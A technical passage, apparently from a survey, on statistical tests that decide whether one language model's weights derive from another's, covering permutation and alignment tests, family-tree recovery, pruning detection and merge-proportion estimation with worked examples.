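With so few units, we can check this by counting. Six units have 720 possible orders, and only six of these have a correlation of 0.943 or more: the original order and the five that swap two adjacent units. The true p-value is 6/720, or 0.0083, so the *t*-distribution overstates the evidence in this example. It is a good approximation at ordinary thresholds for the 11,008 hidden units in each block of a Llama 7B model. But only the ranking test is exact, and an extremely small p-value from the faster version is not a precise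 probability.

The slower test uses the same table. If φ is the sum of the cosines between units with the same number, the original order scores 4.27. Only one of the other 719 orders, the one that swaps units 3 and 4, scores higher. Trying all 720 orders would give a p-value of 2/720, or 0.0028, while 99 random shuffles would most often give 0.01.

A model has many blocks, and Fisher's method combines their p-values. If *L* blocks have independent p-values *p*₁, …, *p_L* and the null hypothesis holds, then

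$$X=-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln p_\ell$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom. Suppose the matching in a second block is 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, for which counting gives a p-value of 12/720, or 0.0167. Then *X* is 17.8 and the combined p-value is 0.0014. Simply multiplying 0.0083 by 0.0167 would give 0.00014. That is ten times too small, because the product of two p-values is often small by chance.

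Fisher's method requires independent p-values. The blocks' p-values are independent because each block's units can be shuffled separately, so under the null hypothesis the matching in block 20 provides no information about the matching in block 21. The depth curves in the Pangu dispute lacked this independence.

Zhu and colleagues also use a variant that matches units by behavior. They run both models on the same random token sequences, record each hidden unit's values, and match the units whose values are most similar. The rest of the calculation is the same, and the p-value is valid for any choice of inputs.

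### Results on public models

The main trial used 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture and documented histories. Of their 210 pairs, 69 are related and 141 are independent. With the ranked distance, every related pair got a p-value of 0.01. With either matching method, every related pair got 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, about the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic handles at full precision. The p-values of the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theorem predicts.

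The ranked distance is limited because its p-value cannot fall below 0.01. Among 141 independent pairs, one or two should reach 0.01 by chance, making them indistinguishable from the related pairs. The matching methods leave a very large gap between independent and related pairs.

Llemma is the hardest of Llama 2 7B's documented descendants to detect, because its training continued for another 750 billion tokens. Its HuRef score had fallen to 0.226, yet both matching methods gave p-values at the limit of computer arithmetic. Such small p-values are possible because each block has 11,008 hidden units. If only a tenth of a block's units still match their counterparts and the rest match at random, the Spearman correlation is about 0.1, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻²⁶ for that block. Fisher's method combines 32 such blocks into a p-value of around 10⁻⁷⁵⁰.

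This sensitivity also means the p-value doesn't measure how much of a model came from another. Vicuna, which is a light fine-tune, has the same reported p-value as Llemma.

The leaked Miqu model has 70 billion parameters and the same architecture as Llama 2 70B. Zhu and colleagues matched the rows of *U* in Llama 2 70B with those of Miqu and two other models of this architecture. The p-value was again 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less for Miqu, compared with 0.571 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.539 for Palmyra-Fin 70B. Because the p-value comes from the symmetry of the hidden units, the two comparison models are only a sanity check. They would be far too few if the evidence depended on a reference set, as it did in the Solar Open dispute.

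Anyone with the weights can repeat such a comparison. Ahmed's *LLM Model Tracing* provides code that runs the matching test on two models with a single command.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The guarantee requires that the training of θ₁ treat all positions alike. Zhu and colleagues give an example of a violation that they call contrived, a learning rate that depends on a unit's number. If unit 1 always learned fastest, it might develop in a characteristic way in every model trained this way, and the units of two independent models could then agree in their order. Both models would need such a bias, because if only one had it, the order of the other's units would still be random and the two orders would agree only by chance. An initialization that gives particular positions fixed weights would cause the same problem if both developers used it.

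Dropout, a more realistic case, switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step to make the network less dependent on any one of them. Once these choices are fixed, a unit's position affects its training. If the list of choices switches off unit 5 at step 1, moving a unit from position 5 to position 900 changes how it is trained. Zhu and colleagues extend the theorem to random training procedures like this one. Reordering the units in the list doesn't change how likely the list is, so a shuffled copy of the model is still as likely as the original. The extension assumes that the two models' lists are independent, which would be false if a developer reused the same random choices with new starting weights. Developers of language models now rarely use dropout.

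Rounding errors also slightly break the equivariance equation. Computers add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on position, and the tiny differences this causes can grow over a training run. The same extension covers these errors, provided they don't systematically favor particular positions.

Reordering a model after training is much more likely to matter. If someone fine-tunes Llama 2 and then shuffles its units, they no longer line up with the original's and the test loses its power. Zhu and colleagues disguised three models from the Llama 2 family by reordering, rotating and rescaling their weights without changing their outputs, then compared them with Llama 2 7B.

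| Disguised model | p-value, matched weights | p-value, matched behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself | 0.517 | 0.323 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 0.688 | 0.857 |
| Nous-Hermes Llama 2 7B | 0.772 | 0.240 |

These are typical values for independent models, even though one of the three is Llama 2 itself. A high p-value is therefore no evidence that a model is original if its developer had a reason to hide its source. Zhu and colleagues' other test still works on models disguised this way, but there is no proof that its p-values are valid.

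Randomly shuffling an independent model cannot create a false positive, because one random order is no more likely than another to match θ₁. But an accuser could create one deliberately by reordering the units of their own model to match a rival's and publishing the result. The test would then return a tiny p-value for two separately trained models. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since the accuser's file is no longer the direct output of training. The risk disappears if the accuser's weights were public before the rival model existed, as Llama 2's were when Miqu appeared. Two developers could also end up with matching orders without any copying if each sorted their units by the same rule, such as from most to least active.

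The test also requires both models to have the same number of hidden units, so it cannot handle a model whose MLPs have been pruned to a smaller width. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) obtains exact p-values without using the weights. It relies on the order in which a model saw its training data, so outsiders can check the result only if the developer discloses that order.

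## Tests that align two models before comparing them

Shuffling a copied model's hidden units defeats the exact permutation test. Alignment tests get around this by first matching units or directions in one model to those in the other. A search for the best match always finds one, even between unrelated models, so a good fit proves little by itself. Zhu et al. and Zhang handle this problem differently, but both produce a number that looks like a p-value and lacks the exact test's guarantee.

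### Matching the same units twice

Anyone who shuffles the hidden units of a gated MLP has to reorder the rows of *G* and *U* in the same way to preserve its output. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that no harmless change can reorder one without the other.

Their matching-agreement test uses this link. They run both models on passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and record the values that each row of *G* and *U* produces. An assignment algorithm then pairs the two models' units by their gate values and, separately, by their up values. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, both pairings should recover the same shuffle. For each block, the test computes the Spearman correlation between the two pairings and converts it to a probability with the *t*-distribution. It then combines the probabilities across blocks with Fisher's method.

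Suppose a copied model has six hidden units in shuffled order, and the two pairings come out as follows.

| Unit in the parent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner by gate values | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Partner by up values | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The gate pairing has a correlation of only 0.2 with the original order, so a test based on position shows nothing unusual. But the gate and up pairings differ only on units 4 and 5, and their correlation with each other is 0.943. Of the 720 possible pairings by up values, 6 correlate at least this strongly with the gate pairing, which gives a p-value of 6/720, or 0.0083. This assumes that for independent models every pairing by up values is equally likely, whatever the gate pairing is. The symmetry of the hidden units guarantees the corresponding condition in the exact test, but there is no such guarantee here.

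The test also withstands changes to the main channel. Learned gains seemed to rule out general rotations of that channel, but Zhu and colleagues found a way past them. They multiply the old gains Γ into the matrix *W* that follows, rotate the channel by *R*, and install arbitrary new gains Γ′, which the new matrix cancels:

$$W'=W\,\Gamma R^\top\,\Gamma'^{-1}.$$

The new gains can be any nonzero numbers, so a rotated model's gains can look ordinary. Rotating three members of the Llama 2 family in this way lowered their HuRef invariant terms to between 0.03 and 0.16, while independent models scored up to 0.13. The new matrices compensate for the rotation, so the values inside the MLP's hidden units change only in order and scale. The matching-agreement test therefore returned 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less for all three rotated models.

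### Calibration on 141 independent pairs

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on the same 21 Llama-architecture models. Every related pair again scored 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less. The results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be, both in individual blocks and after combining all 32. However, Zhu and colleagues state that the results are no longer exact p-values, and they leave open whether any test of this kind can provide exact ones.

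The two pairings can agree without any copying. Two independent models may each develop a hidden unit with the same gate behavior and up behavior, perhaps because the pattern is useful for predicting text. Both pairings will then match these two units, wherever they are. This coincidence is harmless in the exact test because the units' positions are still random, but it counts as evidence of a relationship in the matching-agreement test.

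If 1% of the 11,008 hidden units in each Llama 7B block had a true counterpart in an independent model and the rest matched at random, the correlation in each block would be about 0.01. That is roughly the size of its chance variation, so the shared units would not be detectable from one block. Combining all 32 blocks, however, would typically give a p-value around 10⁻⁸. The actual p-values were spread evenly, which suggests that the independent models in this trial shared far fewer than 1% of their hidden units.

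How far this extends to other models is less certain, partly because all 21 models have the same architecture. They also descend from only six models that developers trained from scratch, so the 141 pairs involve only 15 combinations of families. Comparing two fine-tunes of Llama 2 with the same model from another family is closer to repeating one trial than to running two. If there were only 15 separate trials, finding no false matches would be compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level, compared with 2% for 141 separate trials.

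The two OLMo models trained on the same data provide a more demanding check. Their matching-agreement results were 0.809 after 100 million tokens, 0.443 after 1 billion, 0.343 after 10 billion and 0.027 after 18 billion. Zhu and colleagues see little difference between the checkpoints. A result of 0.027 or lower would occur at least once in four independent tests about 10% of the time, so the last value isn't alarming, but the steady decline is worth testing over longer training. Developers now train models of this size on trillions of tokens, and any tendency for models with the same data to develop the same units might take that long to appear.

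### Retraining an MLP from scratch

Zhu and colleagues could not list every harmless change that an evader might make, so they tried a more general attack. They replaced one MLP in Vicuna 7B v1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, with a new one that was twice as wide and had random weights. They trained the new MLP for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs, then compared it with the corresponding MLP in Llama 2. They reasoned that if some set of weights could preserve the outputs and fool the test, training from scratch would be about as likely to produce it as to produce weights close to the original.

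They repeated this for each of the 32 blocks. In every block except block 31, the new MLP imitated the old one closely, and the results ranged from 10⁻¹⁷⁴ to 10⁻⁶¹⁴. In block 31, the final error was about 200 times higher than in any other block, but the result was still around 10⁻²⁶.

This makes the test hard to evade by retraining individual layers, but it can also lead to false positives. The new MLP inherited no weights and only learned from the old one's outputs, as a distilled student does, so it should count as independent under the definition of independence. Taken by itself, the new MLP in block 1 is therefore a false positive, with a value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁹. The verdict on Vicuna as a whole is still correct because the rest of the model came from Llama 2.

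The experiment shows that two MLPs that compute nearly the same function can develop matching units from separate starting points. Ordinary distillation gives a student much more freedom, since the student has to reproduce only the teacher's final outputs, not those of every layer. The trial on 21 models doesn't show whether a freshly initialized student could still trigger the test.

The same effect lets the test work on models without gated MLPs, such as GPT-2. Zhu and colleagues train a gated MLP to imitate the first MLP of each model and compare the two imitations. The test gave 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and between 0.36 and 0.77 for three independent pairs. It can also compare MLPs of different widths by padding the narrower one with zeros, so it can be used on pruned models.

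### How MDIR turns a rotation into a p-value

Zhu and colleagues also tried to undo a disguise directly, by calculating the rotation that best maps a weight matrix of one model onto the corresponding matrix of the other. They abandoned this method because it aligned independent models too. A rotation in thousands of dimensions can be adjusted in so many ways that it can fit almost any two matrices to some degree.

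MDIR, Zhang's method, begins with the same calculation but measures how close the fitted rotation is to a permutation (a simple reordering), rather than how good the fit is. People who disguise a copied model usually reorder its main channel, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves the order alone, so in either case the rotation between a model and its descendant should be nearly a permutation. The rotation between unrelated models should be random.

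Let *E* and *E*′ be the embedding matrices of the two models, restricted to tokens that appear in both vocabularies. Each row is a token and each of the *n* columns is an entry of the main channel. The first step is to find the rotation *X* that minimizes

$$\lVert E'-EX^\top\rVert_F .$$

"Rotation" here includes reflections. The best rotation comes from the singular value decomposition of the *n* × *n* matrix *E*′ᵀ*E* = *ASB*ᵀ, where *A* and *B* are rotations and *S* contains the singular values. Dropping *S* gives the solution, *Ũ* = *AB*ᵀ. It is unique if *E*′ᵀ*E* has full rank, which requires at least *n* shared tokens. Zhang expects most pairs of vocabularies to share more than 10,000.

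The second step finds the permutation matrix *P* closest to *Ũ*, using an assignment algorithm. The score is the trace

$$c=\max_P\operatorname{tr}(P\,\tilde U^\top),$$

which adds up the entries of *Ũ* in the positions where *P* has a 1. Suppose that *n* is 3 and

$$\tilde U=\begin{pmatrix}0.34&0.94&0\\0&0&1\\0.94&-0.34&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best permutation takes the second entry of row 1, the third of row 2 and the first of row 3. That gives *c* = 0.94 + 1 + 0.94 = 2.88, close to the maximum of 3.

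The last step bounds the probability of such a score under the null hypothesis, which in MDIR means that *Ũ* is a uniformly random rotation. For a permutation chosen in advance, the trace would then behave much like a standard normal variable, whatever the value of *n*, and the probability of reaching *c* would be at most about exp(−*c*²/2). But the algorithm picks the best of *n*! permutations. Multiplying by the number of candidates corrects for this:

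$$p\le n!\;e^{-c^2/2}.$$

In the three-dimensional example, the bound is 6 × 0.0158, or about 0.095, and even a perfect permutation would only reach 0.067. Real models produce far smaller values because *c* can grow in proportion to *n*. The exponent then grows with *n*², while ln *n*! grows only slightly faster than *n*.

Zhang derives the exponent from a limit theorem for large *n* and sets a remaining error term to zero "for simplicity". This omission is harmless. By a classical result on random rotations, the average of every even power of the trace is no larger than for a standard normal variable, and the odd powers average zero. The average of exp(*t* · trace) is therefore at most exp(*t*²/2) for any positive *t*. Markov's inequality with *t* = *c* then gives the bound exp(−*c*²/2) for every *n*, with no error term. The proof assumes that the rotation is random.

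### Replacing the tokenizer

Because MDIR relies on the embeddings, someone who copies a model might try to evade detection by discarding them. Zhang tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model whose main channel has *n* = 896 entries. Before training, Zhang replaced its tokenizer with the one from GPT-NeoX, set all the new embeddings to zero, and left the other weights unchanged. Zhang then trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens of web text and compared it with the original at points during training.

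| Tokens of further training | Trace *c* | Reported p-value | Main-channel entries matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | Not significant | 110 of 896 |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ | 828 of 896 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ | 896 of 896 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ | 896 of 896 |

The p-values can be checked from the traces. The natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199. A trace of 94.5 gives *c*²/2 = 4,465, so the bound is exp(5,199 − 4,465), or exp(734). The first result is not significant because a bound above 1 places no limit on a probability. A trace of 179.6 gives *c*²/2 = 16,128, so the bound is exp(−10,929), or about 10⁻⁴⁷⁴⁶. The difference from the reported 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ comes from rounding the trace to one decimal place.

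The new embeddings drifted back towards the old arrangement because the inherited blocks still responded differently to different entries of the main channel. Training could reduce the error fastest by putting each token's information in the entries where those blocks could use it. After 4.82 billion tokens, every entry matched its original counterpart, although none of the original embeddings remained. Developers who replace a tokenizer would normally train for at least that long to get a usable model.

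Adding noise is an even worse way to evade the test. Zhang added random noise to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B, making the noise as large as the embeddings. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, fell from 50.4% to 27.1%. The plain cosine between the old and new embeddings fell to 0.71, but the trace was still 1,022 out of a possible 1,024, because fitting one rotation to tens of thousands of tokens averages out most of the noise.

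A simpler trick, flipping the sign of every entry in the main channel, would defeat this step of MDIR as described. The flip is harmless if the matrices change accordingly, but it turns *Ũ* into roughly the negative of a permutation. The algorithm considers only permutations with positive entries, so the best trace for an otherwise exact copy would be zero. Allowing sign flips would fix the problem. It would multiply the number of candidates by 2ⁿ, but for *n* = 896 this raises the trace at which the bound drops below 1 only from 102 to 108.

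A general rotation of the main channel would also hide the permutation, so Zhang warns that a non-significant result does not rule out a relationship. MDIR can then use *Ũ* itself to align the attention and MLP matrices and look for permutations there.

### What the null model assumes

MDIR's p-values depend on *Ũ* being uniformly random when two models are independent. Zhang proves this for the case where *E*′ has independent Gaussian entries and *E* is any fixed matrix of full rank. Rotating the channel dimension of *E*′ gives an equally likely matrix and rotates *Ũ* in the same way, so no orientation of *Ũ* is more likely than any other. Only one of the two models has to meet the Gaussian condition, because *E* can have any structure as long as it has full rank.

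Software commonly draws starting embeddings from a Gaussian distribution, so the condition can hold before training. After training, related words have related vectors, and the entries are no longer independent. This wouldn't matter if training treated all directions of the main channel alike, because an orientation that was random at the start would then stay random. In the notation of the permutation test, π(*A*(θ⁰)) = *A*(π(θ⁰)) would have to hold for every rotation π, not just every reordering.

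Two common parts of training make the equation fail for rotations. Gains act on individual entries of the main channel, so their effect depends on the choice of axes. The Adam optimizer's effect does too, because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, so a gradient of (3, 4) produces a step proportional to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which has a different length and a different direction relative to the gradient.

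Trained models may therefore develop preferred axes. Suppose that two independent models each used a single entry of the main channel to represent the same property of tokens, such as how common they are. *Ũ* would have a value near 1 at the position that pairs these entries, and the search over permutations would find it wherever the entries were. Reordering would not remove this match, just as it would not separate two units that happen to behave alike in the matching-agreement test.

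The bound is sensitive to small departures of this kind. For *n* = 896, a random rotation should give a best trace of around 90. The bound is 1 at a trace of 102.0, 10⁻¹⁰ at 102.2, and 10⁻⁴⁶ at 103. If about fifteen of the 896 entries lined up in two independent models, the p-value could drop from not significant to extremely small.

The extreme p-values are accurate probabilities only for a random rotation, although Zhang defends them as "not a numerical artifact" but an accurate probability that the weights could have come from unrelated initializations. A p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ rules out that *Ũ* is a random rotation, but it does not distinguish between the two remaining explanations, which are shared ancestry and some feature of training that gives independent models the same axes. If the second explanation applied to even one independent pair in 10,000, the real false-positive rate would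 be at least 1 in 10,000, however small the calculated p-value was.

### How well the null model holds up

The experimental evidence favors Zhang's interpretation. Zhang trained a model on each combination of two seeds and two datasets, one of general web text and one of mathematics. Models with the same seed had clearly matching embeddings even though their data differed, but MDIR found no significant match between models trained on the same data from different seeds. If the optimizer, the gains or the data alone created common axes, models with different seeds should have matched too. However, these models had only 291 million parameters, and the longest run lasted only 12 billion tokens.

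Among 25 larger public models, MDIR detected every documented relationship and found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large models from different Chinese developers. Zhang points out that the verdicts satisfy the rules of an equivalence relation. The most informative of these rules is transitivity, which held because whenever A matched B and B matched C, A also matched C. Accidental matches would tend to break this pattern. The other two rules hold almost automatically, since any model matches itself and swapping the two models doesn't change the trace. On a separate benchmark, any threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ gave the same verdicts.

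A handful of shared axes might push an independent pair just past the threshold. A trace slightly above the threshold is therefore much weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, and an investigator should compare it with traces from independent models of the same width. But a few shared axes could not produce the final trace of 325.9 in the tokenizer experiment, which is more than three times what chance would give. A trace that large is convincing even if the null model is only approximately right.

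MDIR's matching can also give a p-value without assuming random rotations. Under the same assumptions as in the exact permutation test, training treats the positions in the main channel alike. So if two models are independent, every permutation *P* is equally likely to be the best match, however structured the embeddings are. A random permutation leaves one entry in place on average, and the probability that it leaves *k* or more in place is at most 1/*k*!.

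In the tokenizer experiment, this rule gives a probability of 10⁻²²⁵⁸ once all 896 entries match. This is much less extreme than 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶, but it doesn't depend on the embeddings being Gaussian. The rule also detects the relationship at 1.64 billion tokens, where MDIR's own bound did not. At that point 110 entries were in their original places, which would happen by chance with probability at most 10⁻¹⁷⁸. The rule fails if the copier has reordered the main channel, which leaves only the trace.

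Exact p-values and resistance to shuffling are hard to combine because shuffling destroys the order of a model's parts and leaves only their content, which independent training could in principle reproduce. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* avoids this conflict by using the order of the training data, which a copier cannot change by rearranging weights. The developer need not disclose the full order. The relative order of the Wikipedia articles, for example, could be enough for an outsider to run the test.

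## Direction of descent, merged models and partly copied models

If a test rejects independence between models A and B, at least three histories remain possible: B derives from A, A derives from B, or both derive from a third model C. Most scores, including distance, cosine similarity, correlation and MDIR's trace, stay the same when A and B are swapped, so they cannot distinguish these histories. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that MDIR cannot yet determine which two of three related models are closest, or what their last common ancestor looked like. A single score for the whole pair also cannot show whether only some layers match, or whether a model has a second parent.

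### Which model came first

Distances to a known relative narrow down the possible lines of descent. Suppose C is a public base model, and two rounds of fine-tuning changed the weights by vectors of length 3 and 4. Separate rounds of fine-tuning tend to change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so by the Pythagorean theorem, the two models separated by both rounds are about 5 apart.

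| History | C to A | C to B | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C → A → B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C → B → A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C → A and C → B | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The longest distance is between the two ends of the chain, so the remaining model is in the middle. But this identifies the direction only if C is known to be the oldest. Otherwise, the distances in the first row fit B → A → C just as well, or A as the parent of both. The method also fails if the common ancestor is an unreleased checkpoint.

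Release dates are the most obvious way to find the oldest model. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, checked over 400,000 documented relationships and found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of them. This makes upload order a good rule for filling in missing metadata, but it is weaker in a dispute because the sample consists of relationships that uploaders declared, and someone hiding a source may also have reason to mislead people about timing. An upload date only proves that a model existed by then. Miqu's upload date, for example, is when someone leaked it, not when Mistral trained it.

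### Recovering a whole family tree

When there are many models, software can look for the tree that best explains all the distances between them. MoTHer, Horwitz and colleagues' method from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, does this using only the weights. It first clusters the models into families by distance. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, it replaces Euclidean distance with the rank of the difference between two weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they differ. LoRA keeps this rank small, and the rank tends to grow with each further round of fine-tuning.

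To find the direction, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

$$k=\sum_{\ell}\frac{E\big[(w_\ell-\mu_\ell)^4\big]}{\big(E\big[(w_\ell-\mu_\ell)^2\big]\big)^2}.$$

Here *w*_ℓ stands for the weights of layer ℓ, μ_ℓ is their average, and *E* is the average over the layer. A layer with normally distributed weights contributes 3. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises almost steadily while a model learns from broad data and falls while it specializes in a narrow task. They tentatively suggest that broad data require more diverse weights, including more extreme ones. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but none changed consistently in one direction.

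MoTHer then assigns a cost to every possible link from a parent *i* to a child *j*:

$$M_{ij}=D_{ij}+\lambda\,P_{ij}.$$

*D* is the distance, and *P* is 1 if the kurtosis changes in the wrong direction for that link and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ is 0.3 times the average distance, so a very short distance can outweigh a kurtosis change in the wrong direction. An algorithm finds the tree with the lowest total score in which every model except the root has exactly one parent.

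Horwitz and colleagues tested this on image classifiers they fine-tuned themselves. They counted a link as correct only if both its position and direction were right.

| Collection | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with varied ranks | 105 | 100% |
| LoRA with equal ranks | 105 | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 105 | 94% |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning mixed | 105 | 83% |
| One tree with five levels | 121 | 79% |

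The result for the mixed collection is uncertain, because the paper gives 90% for each of the five trees and, in its text, 90% overall. All the errors in the fully fine-tuned collection came from kurtosis indicating the wrong direction of descent. Kurtosis also stopped falling steadily in runs whose learning rate was too high for the model to learn properly.

A more basic limitation is that MoTHer's user must specify whether each model was generalizing or specializing, because kurtosis is expected to change in opposite directions in the two cases. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, Horwitz and colleagues chose generalization because each version was a better general-purpose model. MoTHer then recovered all but one link, making version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling. In a dispute, the choice can be much less clear. Llemma's 750 billion tokens of further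 training could count as specialization in mathematics or as more pretraining, and the wrong choice would favor the wrong direction of descent.

A copier could also change the kurtosis without affecting the model's output. Suppose the weights in a gated MLP's up matrix are normally distributed. If the copier doubles half of its rows and halves the matching columns of the down matrix, the changes cancel out, but the kurtosis of both matrices rises from 3 to about 4.1. If the investigator assumes specialization, the copy now looks more like the parent.

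MoTHer also did much worse on real collections. In the *Model Atlas* paper, Horwitz and colleagues tested it on three groups of related models from Hugging Face, and its accuracy was 33%, 19% and 51%. They found that kurtosis generalized poorly and that the nearest model was often not the parent. One reason is exact duplicates, since a copy is as far from every other model as the original is. Quantized versions cause nearly the same ambiguity.

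Their replacement method infers direction from upload times and also uses patterns in how people publish models. It treats duplicates and quantized models as having no children, which is true of 99.41% of quantized models on the site. It also looks for chains of checkpoints from a single training run and groups of siblings from a search over training settings. Accuracy on the same three groups rose to 79%, 80% and 85%. These rules describe ordinary publishing habits, so they are more useful for mapping a repository than for investigating a developer who may not have followed them.

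### Testing every layer against every other

A model may inherit only some of another's layers, or have them in different positions. Localized testing compares each block of one model with each block of the other. Zhu and colleagues did this with their matching-agreement test, which also works on MLPs of different widths.

One test compared each of the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B with each of the 28 blocks of Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had described as a pruned version of the 8B model. If the results behave like p-values, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ should produce only about 0.09 false matches across the 896 comparisons. All 28 blocks of the smaller model matched a block of the larger one, in the same order. The only blocks of the 8B model without a match were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta appears to have removed every sixth block from block 11 onwards.

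The test also indicated which hidden units survived. In the first MLP, the matches were spread across the whole original range, so Meta had not simply kept the first 8,192 units.

For the 16-block Llama 3.2 1B, the test found 13 matches:

| Blocks of Llama 3.2 1B | Matching blocks of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 |
| 12, 13, 14 | No match below 10⁻⁴ |
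| 15, 16 | 31, 32 |

The regular spacing suggests that the three unmatched blocks came from blocks 24, 27 and 30. If so, the test failed to detect them, perhaps because pruning and retraining had changed them too much, so a block without a match is not necessarily new. The test gave similar results on Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, a pruned descendant of Llama 2 7B, matching 23 of its 24 blocks.

The pattern of matches doesn't prove which model came from the other. Inserting four new blocks into a 28-block model and widening the rest could produce the same gaps. For the Llama models, Meta's own account establishes the direction.

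Repeated layers are better evidence of direction. Zhang and Goldstein compared the value matrices of the 48-layer SOLAR 10.7B with those of the 32-layer Mistral 7B. SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's technical report also states, so Mistral's layers 9 to 24 appear twice. If Mistral were instead a cut-down SOLAR, SOLAR would already have contained sixteen pairs of matching layers, which ordinary training from scratch would not produce. Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner, which doesn't search for shifted layers, found no match for SOLAR.

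Tests can also compare individual matrices rather than whole blocks. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines attention with other kinds of layers, and some of its layers come from Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues applied their position-based matching test to individual matrices of the two models. The table gives the results for the embeddings and the first block.

| Matrix | Reported p-value |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
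| Query | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Key | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Value | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Attention output | 0.010 |
| Gate | 0.517 |
| Up | 0.716 |
| Down | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two models probably share the embeddings and some of the attention matrices. An average over the whole model could have hidden this, because the gate and up matrices show no sign of a relationship.

The small p-values need careful interpretation, because the proof that such p-values are exact concerns hidden units that training treats alike. The rows of the embedding matrix are not interchangeable in that way, since each row always represents the same token. The down matrix could have matched even if StripedHyena's developers had not copied it. Its rows correspond to entries of the main channel, and a new matrix trained inside an inherited model can adopt the inherited order of those entries, as the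 new embeddings did in Zhang's tokenizer experiment.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merged model has more than one parent, so a single line of descent cannot describe it. As a simple test case for MoTHer, Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of unrelated image models in equal parts and fine-tuned the results. Cosine similarity identified both parents every time but did not reveal the proportions. One merge had a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the first parent and 0.192 with the second, presumably because the first parent's weights were larger.

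Language-model merges usually combine fine-tunes of the same base, which makes even the parents hard to tell apart. Bin Adil and Aamir's *modelDNA*, released in July 2026, estimates the proportions from the same sampled weights that it uses for cosine similarity. Most merging methods produce approximately a weighted sum of the parents. Because the tool samples the same positions in every model, the sampled weights follow the same sum:

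$$y\approx\sum_i\alpha_i x_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

Here *y* contains the merged model's samples, *x*ᵢ contains the samples of candidate parent *i*, and αᵢ is that parent's proportion. Least squares finds the proportions that minimize the squared error.

Merge proportions are hard to estimate because the parents are nearly identical, with cosines of 0.99 or more. For example, let the parents be *x*₀ = (100, 1, 0) and *x*₁ = (100, 0, 1), where the 100 comes from their shared base. Merging them 60 to 40 gives (100, 0.6, 0.4), and merging them equally gives (100, 0.5, 0.5). The proportions affect only the two small entries, so the cosine between the two merges is above 0.9999.

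Requiring the proportions to add up to 1 makes it possible to subtract one parent from everything:

$$y-x_0\approx\sum_{i\neq 0}\alpha_i\,(x_i-x_0).$$

In the example, (0, −0.4, 0.4) = α₁(0, −1, 1), so α₁ is 0.4. The shared 100 cancels out, so the fit uses only what fine-tuning changed. Bin Adil and Aamir report that without the constraint, the fit returned noise. The constraint adds little information about the proportions, since the large shared part already forces them to add up to almost exactly 1. It mainly helps by preventing small numerical errors in handling the shared part from swamping the differences between the parents.

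The method was tested on merges with published recipes. One of these, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary from layer to layer, with opposite patterns for attention and MLPs. For attention, the estimated proportions had a correlation of 0.999 with the recipe and a maximum error of 0.048. The correlation for the MLPs was 0.970, and the estimate was visibly off only in the first layer, where the parents are so similar that the proportions cannot be determined from the data.

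Over the whole model, the fit gave shares of 64.4% and 35.6%, although the recipe averages out to equal shares across the layers. Least squares gives more influence to layers where the parents differ most, so the overall figure is not a simple average. Presenting it as the share of the model that came from each parent would be misleading.

Monarch-7B combines three fine-tunes in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The fit returned 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the recipe. But modelDNA did not certify Monarch as a merge, because it requires separate evidence that a mixture explains the model much better than any single parent. It measures this by the gain:

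$$\text{gain}=1-\frac{\text{error of the best mixture}}{\text{error of the best single candidate}}.$$

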